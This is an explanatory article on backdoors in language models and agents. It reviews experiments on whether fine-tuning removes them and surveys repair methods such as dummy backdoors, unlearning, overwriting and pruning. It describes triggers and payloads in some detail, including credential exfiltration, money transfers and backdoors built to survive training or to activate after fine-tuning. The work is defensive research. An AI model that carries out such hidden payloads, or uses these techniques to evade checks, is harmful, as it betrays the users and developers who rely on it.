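Many developers now train language models to act as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. Zhan and colleagues examined what this training does to a backdoor in a model that someone else supplied. The trigger was a comment in computer code, and the payload was a command that sent a file of passwords and other credentials to the attacker.

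The developer in the experiment first fine-tuned the model for 3,000 updates on clean records of an agent fixing software. They then trained it for 150 steps with reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for solving new problems. Before release, the attacker had given the "strengthened" models in the table extra training designed to help the backdoor survive.

| Model | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
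|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen 3B | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen 7B | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen 7B | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 30B | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen 30B | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors all started at 100%, so fine-tuning removed most of their effect and reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. This may be partly because the reinforcement learning hardly moved the weights. Its learning rate was at most a hundredth of the fine-tuning rate, and it had a twentieth as many updates, which made it about 2,000 times weaker by the crude measure of learning rate multiplied by updates. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the long, intensive reinforcement learning large companies use.

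In some tests, the success rate rose. When the trigger appeared at the first possible point in a task, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12%. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so this increase could easily be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, the rate in the 7B model rose from 51% to 70%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Zhan and colleagues did not determine the cause.

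That earlier version also shows how much the figures depend on the way the data is divided. It used the same procedures but allowed the attacker and the developer to have some tasks in common. With the trigger placed at random, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the 3B model after fine-tuning was 49%, compared with 8% in the main experiment. In the 7B model, it was 40%, compared with 20%.

The team also tested whether more fine-tuning would remove what remained of the backdoor. Another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered the 7B model's rate only from 20% to 17%, and 800 more lowered it to 16%. The team then started from a model at 17% and ran 3,100 updates on new data, which lowered the rate to 2%.

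This fits the prediction that repetition has less and less effect as the model fits its data. But the new data contained failed attempts to fix software, whereas the old data contained successful ones, so novelty may not fully explain the result. The team did not check whether the model stayed as useful.

The 30B results need more caution because planting the backdoor badly damaged the model. The original model solved 101 of 300 standard software problems, and the backdoored one solved 20. Anyone who knew the original score would have rejected the backdoored model for that drop alone.

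### When the trigger survives but the payload changes

Further training can also change a backdoor into something else. Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, an agent model, and then trained the model to have a second backdoor whose trigger and payload the defender knew. Triggers included a city's name, a range of internet addresses, a language and a formal writing style, while payloads included deleting a file and transferring money. The second round of training was not clean fine-tuning, because its data contained a trigger, but none of its examples used the original trigger or payload.

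Across 115 experiments, the second round erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. It left the original fully active in about 15% of cases and partly active in 10%. In the other 19%, the original trigger still worked but produced the second backdoor's payload, which Huang and colleagues call rerouting. A test for only the original payload would miss these backdoors, even though the attacker's trigger still made the agent do something harmful.

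Rerouting was most common when the two triggers were of the same kind, such as two city names, and in those cases the original backdoor never survived unchanged. Huang and colleagues had trained the agent to write a particular phrase whenever it recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same kind shared a phrase. They suggest that the second round of training replaced the action attached to the phrase, but that the agent still recognised the original trigger.

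Backdoors were harder to remove when a model contained several. When the team planted two to four together and then added another, each of the original backdoors had only about a 36% chance of being erased. This is a realistic concern because more than one contributor could attack the same training run.

The defender planned to train the second backdoor away afterwards, hoping this would also remove the original. It usually did, with the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs for which Huang and colleagues give individual results. However, when they examined the activations of one treated model, they found traces of the original trigger in its middle layers, even though the model behaved properly. They do not report whether later training could reconnect those traces to a harmful action.

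### Fine-tuning that activates a hidden behaviour

Further training can also make a safe-looking model dangerous. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared models that behaved normally when released but misbehaved after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. The user's own training switches on the misbehavior, so this is not a backdoor in the usual sense, which requires a special input. The attacker needs no access to the user's data.

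In one test, the hidden behaviour was answering harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the prepared Llama model with 1 billion weights answered 14.2% of them, and the ordinary version answered 13.9%. The team then fine-tuned both versions on four harmless datasets covering general instructions, programming, mathematics and medical questions. Afterwards, the prepared model answered between 52% and 93% of harmful requests, depending on the dataset, and the ordinary one between 9% and 33%. A model with 3 billion weights gave similar results.

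Another hidden behaviour, inserting an advertisement into replies, survived fine-tuning less reliably. The 1-billion-weight model inserted the advertisement in 48% of its replies after fine-tuning on medical questions, but in only 0.1% after fine-tuning on general instructions. General instruction data contain many ordinary replies without advertisements, so training on them may have penalised this behaviour directly.

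The attacker here prepared the whole model before releasing it, which a coordinator of a volunteer run could do but a contributor normally could not. The models were also small, and some lost accuracy. For example, the 3-billion-weight model's score on a mathematics test fell from 68.5% to 56.4%. A user who didn't know the original score would have no reason to find the lower one suspicious.

The result means that even a perfect test of a released model's present behaviour would miss a backdoor that appears only after fine-tuning. A user who plans to train the model further has to test the resulting version.

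### A backdoor that gradient descent cannot change

The experiments leave open whether enough clean training would eventually remove any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some specially built networks, it would not. They call a network persistent under a given loss if the gradient of that loss is exactly zero. An update by gradient descent is then:

new weights = old weights − η × 0 = old weights

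The theorem states that an attacker can convert any neural network into a persistent one that gives the same output as the original on every input. Persistent means that gradient descent does not change the network, whatever the loss, learning rate or number of steps. If the original has a backdoor, the converted network has it too.

The proof uses networks of threshold gates, which output either 0 or 1. The attacker makes three copies of the network and adds a final gate that takes a majority vote. Suppose all three copies answer 1. Changing one weight can affect only the copy that contains it, so at worst the vote is two to one and the final answer is still 1.

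The same applies to the weights of the final gate. It outputs 1 if its three inputs add up to at least 1.5, and since the copies always give the same output, the total is either 0 or 3. A small change to the cut-off, or to the weight of one input, therefore doesn't change the result. Since the output stays constant when any single weight changes slightly, every component of its gradient is zero, and so is the gradient of any loss calculated from it.

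These conditions differ greatly from those in an ordinary language model. The attacker has to redesign the network and roughly triple its size, which a contributor who uploads weight changes cannot do. Language models use activation functions that respond gradually, so their gradients are rarely zero. A user would also soon notice a fully persistent network, because fine-tuning could not teach it anything.

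A narrower version is harder to notice. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that most natural forms of their signature backdoor are also persistent. Ordinary data never contain a valid signature, so the circuit that checks for one stays inactive. If the circuit ends in a threshold gate or a ReLU, its weights receive no gradient, while the rest of the model can learn as usual. This is the extreme case of the toy model, where the backdoor depends only on u. The circuit is still visible in the weights, however.

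The theorem covers only changes that follow the gradient of a loss on the network's output. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of its gradient. This shrinkage is tiny in a typical fine-tuning run. With a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00005, for example, 3,000 steps would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by about 0.15%. Larger changes to many weights at once could break the majority vote or the circuit, and some backdoor-removal methods make such changes.

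### What a user can conclude from having fine-tuned

A user who has fine-tuned a volunteer-trained model on plenty of new data, at a normal learning rate, has probably weakened any crude backdoor. Results on rare-token triggers and ordinary agent backdoors support this. But the user cannot conclude that the backdoor is gone, because backdoors planted by editing weights and backdoors designed to last have survived similar treatment. A short round of reinforcement learning or gentle safety training is very weak evidence that a backdoor has been weakened.

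A falling loss and better benchmark scores do not show whether fine-tuning has removed a backdoor, because they reflect only L_clean. One partial check is to plant a harmless backdoor in a spare copy of the model, apply the same fine-tuning and see whether the backdoor survives. If it does, the fine-tuning was too weak. If it disappears, the result applies only to that backdoor, and the mixed outcomes in Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that another could behave differently.

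A weakened backdoor may also be enough for an attacker. Suppose it works 20% of the time and the attacker can place the trigger in ten unrelated documents that an agent will read. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If a backdoor still works 2% of the time after fine-tuning, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 2% for a single attempt. The protection fine-tuning gives therefore depends partly on how often outsiders can get text into the model's input.

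Fine-tuning may also weaken the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner needs without removing the backdoor, so a scan before fine-tuning has the best chance of recovering the trigger. If the scan finds one, the user can try it again on the fine-tuned model. A second scan and new behavioural tests are still worthwhile after fine-tuning, because the new training may have activated behaviour that the released model did not show.

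## Removing a backdoor without finding it

Clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor only by accident, because nothing in the new data penalises the payload. Several teams have tried to target the backdoor more directly without knowing its trigger. Most of them plant a second backdoor with a trigger they know, and hope that removing that backdoor will also disable the first.

### Planting a dummy backdoor

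Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, began by comparing what different triggers do inside a model. For a trigger t, they measured how far the activations h at layer l move when the trigger joins a prompt x:

shift_l(t) = average over x of [h_l(x with t) − h_l(x)]

One experiment used pairs of planted backdoors with the same payload, which was to answer harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. From the middle layers onwards, two triggers of the same kind, such as two code words, moved the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. When one trigger was a code word and the other was a writing style, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8. One explanation is that different triggers operate the same internal switch between refusing and complying.

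The repair tries to break that switch in two steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each with a harmful answer, and 200 without the word, each with a refusal. The model now has a dummy backdoor.
2. Fine-tune it on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", each with a refusal.

The team tried this on versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion weights. The hidden triggers were a random string of letters, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The triggers worked on 55% to 93% of harmful requests before the repair and on 0% to 7% afterwards. Training on refusals without the dummy was much less effective. In the Llama model, it lowered the Shakespearean backdoor's success rate only from 93% to 88%.

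A model that refuses more often would also produce these results. But the method worked on a backdoor that made models get mathematics problems wrong, when the team added the dummy during the same fine-tuning that planted the hidden backdoor. The Llama model's accuracy on triggered problems rose from 2% to 70.5%, which extra refusals can't explain.

The test conditions favoured the method. Iwahana and colleagues planted all three hidden triggers by fine-tuning, and these were among the triggers whose shifts they had compared at the start. Each result comes from a single run, with 99 test requests for the refusal experiments. They did not test the method against an attacker who knows about it and trains a backdoor to move the activations in a different direction.

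The method also requires the defender to guess the payload. In one experiment, the dummy backdoor made the model begin its replies with "You are stupid", while the hidden one made it answer harmful requests. Removing the dummy lowered the hidden backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but had no useful effect in Mistral. The paper suggests planting a dummy for each of several payloads, but acknowledges that this would take more computation and might damage the model.

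### When unlearning one backdoor removes others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) studied this transfer across a wider range of payloads. It used six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with between 1 and 8 billion weights. Each model had up to eight backdoors, triggered by three rare words such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The eight payloads switched the text to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

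The team then removed one backdoor at a time. It continued training the model on web text and inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples, leaving the text after the trigger unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. This took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens. The same amount of training on text without triggers left the backdoors active, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the removal.

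In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor hardly affected it. The fixed sentences were the hardest to suppress, and still appeared almost every time after the team had removed backdoors of other kinds. These results make it less likely that one dummy will cover every payload.

The Gaperon results are the most relevant to volunteer training, because those models acquired their language-switching backdoors during their original training. The team added the other six backdoors later, as a defender would. Removing the later lower-case backdoor from the 8-billion-weight model reduced the success rates of the original language backdoors, so a repair can weaken a backdoor from an earlier stage of training, although it did so for only some pairs.

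To explain why some pairs affect each other, Bouger and colleagues compared the internal changes that different removals cause. Let d_l(i) be how far removing backdoor i moves component l on prompts that contain the target's trigger. The distance between that removal and a direct removal of the target is:

distance = Σ over l of |d_l(i) − d_l(target)|

The target's success rate stayed high until this distance fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between distance and success rate averaged 0.93, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. But an auditor can't use the distance to predict whether a repair will work, because calculating it requires the trigger, which the auditor doesn't know, and a model that no longer has that backdoor.

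All eight triggers also had the same three-word form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strange three-word phrases. When the team replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the backdoor with the emoji trigger. The team had not chosen that pair of backdoors for strong transfer, so the result doesn't establish how much the form of the trigger matters.

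### Overwriting the old payload

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, present a method called Locphylax that needs less knowledge of the payload. The defender plants two known triggers, both of which make the model reply "What can I say". The training loss has four parts:

loss = L_clean + L_trigger 1 + L_trigger 2 + α × L_cluster

The first part preserves normal answers, and the next two teach the new reply. The last, weighted by α, pulls the final-layer activations for the two triggers closer together. The team found that this training also tends to overwrite the hidden backdoor, so that the attacker's trigger produces "What can I say" too. The defender then trains the model to answer correctly when either known trigger is present, and the model tends to answer correctly when the attacker's trigger is present as well.

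This resembles the rerouting that Huang and colleagues observed, except that the new payload here is a harmless reply.

The paper reports that the average attack success rate fell from about 97% to 4.41%. The 4.41% figure matches the average over three models of 7 or 8 billion weights on a single task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were a short code word, the phrase "Current year 2024" and a passage of Shakespeare, and the payload was the word "Aha" in front of the verdict. The team had first observed the overwriting effect with the year trigger on the same task, so part of the test repeated the conditions in which the team developed the method.

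Lin and colleagues also tested backdoors planted by editing weights or by corrupting the rewards in reinforcement learning. After repair, the attacks' success rates were between 0% and 8.25%. In a harder test, which combined harmful requests with a particular sentence structure as the trigger, 23% of triggered requests still succeeded after repair. The defender needs no information about the trigger but does need clean examples of the task, which are easier to collect for film reviews than for everything people ask a chatbot.

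### Pruning the neurons that a trigger uses

Pruning removes or weakens part of a network. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that weakens the neurons that respond most to a trigger. Since the defender doesn't know the trigger, the method first uses a version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient to search for substitutes, which are three-token strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones.

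It then compares each neuron's average activation on requests with these strings, A_trig, and on normal prompts, A_normal. A neuron with positive activations counts as critical if the increase is large in both absolute and relative terms:

A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, a neuron whose activation rises from 2 to 3.5 counts as critical, but one that rises from 8 to 9.5 doesn't, because its increase is only 19%. In some parts of the network, neurons whose activation changes sign also count. The method shrinks the weights of the critical neurons, about 0.1% of the total, to a small fraction of their size.

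The team tested the method on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, against four attacks, two of which edit weights directly. The average success rate of the original triggers fell from 65% to 2.5%. The method worked least well on Llama-2-7B, where 10% of attacks still succeeded. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the rate fell from 57% to 7%. The team had developed the method on fine-tuned backdoors in two of the five smaller models and reused two of those attacks in the tests, but the weight-editing attacks were new.

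It is unclear what the search finds. The strings resemble the planted triggers only slightly or not at all, and Hughes and colleagues found that similar searches often return jailbreaks that nobody planted. Every model in the test had a backdoor, so the results don't show whether the search would find equally good strings in a clean model. Weakening the neurons behind a jailbreak may still disable a backdoor that uses the same neurons, but finding the strings would not be evidence of a backdoor.

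In their search, Li and colleagues keep a string only if its success rate exceeds 90% of the original trigger's rate. An auditor doesn't know that rate and would have to choose another cut-off, and the paper does not report how well the repair works with one.

The four sets of results measure different things, so the success rates below do not rank the methods.

| Method | What the defender needs | Success rate before and after | Effect on ordinary performance |
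|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | The type of payload | 55–93% → 0–7% | Chat score rose slightly in Llama, was mixed in Qwen and fell by 10–13% in Mistral |
| Unlearning a known backdoor (Bouger and colleagues) | A known backdoor close enough to the hidden one | From almost complete removal to almost none | Removal usually cost less than a point on benchmarks, but planting cost Qwen3-1.7B about six points on a knowledge test |
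| Locphylax (Lin and colleagues) | Clean examples of the task | About 97% → 4.4% on film reviews | Accuracy on film reviews and general knowledge rose slightly |
| Pruning (Li and colleagues) | The type of payload and a cut-off for the search | 65% → 2.5% on average | Models kept about 97% of their scores on average |

Bouger and colleagues attribute the six-point loss to the web text used in training rather than to the backdoors themselves. A defender who planted a known backdoor in the same way would still see this loss.

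### Correcting a function without trusting it

These methods rely on experiments, but *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some simple tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. The defence works even on undetectable backdoors, because the defender never has to decide whether a backdoor exists. The defender asks the model about random inputs and calculates the answer to the original input from its responses, instead of trusting the model's direct answer.

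Suppose the correct function multiplies a number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keeps the last two digits. The correct answer for 12 is 84. An attacker has changed the model so that it answers 5 for 12 and is correct everywhere else. The defender knows that the correct function is linear but doesn't know the multiplier or which input the attacker changed. For an input x, they draw a random number r and calculate:

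answer = model(x + r) − model(r)

Both the sum and the difference keep only their last two digits. With x = 12 and r = 30, the model gives 94 for 42 and 10 for 30, and the difference is 84. The attacker can choose x but cannot predict r, so the defender will probably avoid the altered input in both questions. In this example, only r = 0 and r = 12 lead to a wrong answer, so the chance of an error is 2%. If the defender draws three values of r and takes the majority answer, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

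More generally, if the backdoor affects a share ε of inputs, each calculation is wrong with probability at most 2ε. The correction is therefore more reliable when the trigger is rare, even though a rare trigger makes the backdoor hard to find by testing. The defender needs no labelled examples and only black-box access to the model.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cover functions on real numbers that are close to linear or polynomial. A polynomial's values at enough points on a line determine its value everywhere on that line, so a defender can again calculate the value at x without querying the model at x. Real numbers require more care than the example above because no method can draw a real number with every value equally likely. These corrections are local, meaning the defender repeats the calculation for each input.

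They also give a global correction, which produces a whole new function. It applies when the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, one whose output depends mainly on a few parity patterns. A parity pattern depends only on whether the number of "yes" values among chosen yes-or-no inputs is even or odd. The defender estimates how closely the model's answers follow each pattern and rebuilds the function from the strongest ones. If answers are coded as 1 and −1, a backdoor that affects a fraction ε of inputs changes each pattern's strength by at most 2ε.

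These results don't cover language models because nobody knows a comparable rule for language. The defender can't add random text to a question about chemistry, subtract the reply to the random text and get the answer to the question. The proofs also require the correct answers to have a simple mathematical form, and many prompts have no single correct answer. A rough practical substitute is to paraphrase each prompt before the model reads it. This may destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording, but a trigger based on the prompt's topic survives, and no theorem limits how often the method fails.

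### Checking a repair without the trigger

In the language-model experiments, researchers measured each success rate by putting the planted trigger into prompts before and after the repair. An auditor of a volunteer-trained model cannot do this. They don't know whether the model had a backdoor, so they cannot tell whether a repair succeeded, failed or was unnecessary.

The defender can measure the dummy trigger's success rate, but a low rate can be badly misleading because the hidden backdoor may still work. In the experiment where the dummy trigger made the model insert an insult and the hidden backdoor made it answer harmful requests, the dummy's success rate fell to 2% or less in all three models, but the hidden backdoor still worked on between 48% and 84% of triggered requests.

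Other tests have the same limits after a repair as before it. The retraining may also make a scan less informative, as clean fine-tuning can, so it makes sense to scan the model first and keep an unrepaired copy.

A blind trial would give better evidence. One person could plant harmless test backdoors in copies of the model, using various triggers and payloads, and another could repair the copies without knowing what they contained. If this removed all 20 test backdoors, the auditor could be 95% confident that the repair fails on fewer than about 14% of backdoors of that kind, since (1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05. The result would not apply to a contributor's backdoor that works differently.

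Repair can still lower the risk even though nobody can confirm that it worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. The repair removes 95% of the types it was designed for and none of the others, and each group makes up half of the possible backdoors. The remaining risk is:

1% × (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.53%

The repair nearly halves the risk, but almost all the remaining risk comes from backdoors it misses. If the attacker deliberately chose one of those, the repair would not reduce the risk at all.

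### When repair is worth the cost

Repair makes most sense when a user intends to deploy the model anyway and is worried about a particular payload, such as answers to dangerous requests. The dummy method took less than nine minutes on one graphics card for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so even a modest chance of removing a backdoor could justify it. The user should run the same benchmarks before and after the repair, because the loss in performance varied between models.

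The case for these repairs is weaker for a model fresh from its original training. Such a model may not refuse harmful requests at all, leaving no refusal behaviour to restore. A user who plans to add safety training should do so before the repair, since later fine-tuning can change a model's hidden behaviour again. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, the closest evidence is the pruning test on Llama 2, which used backdoors planted after the original training.

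Repair is a poor substitute for limiting what the model can do. If a user cannot identify the likely payload, it is better to deny an agent access to passwords and money transfers, because that limits the harm even from a backdoor the repair missed.
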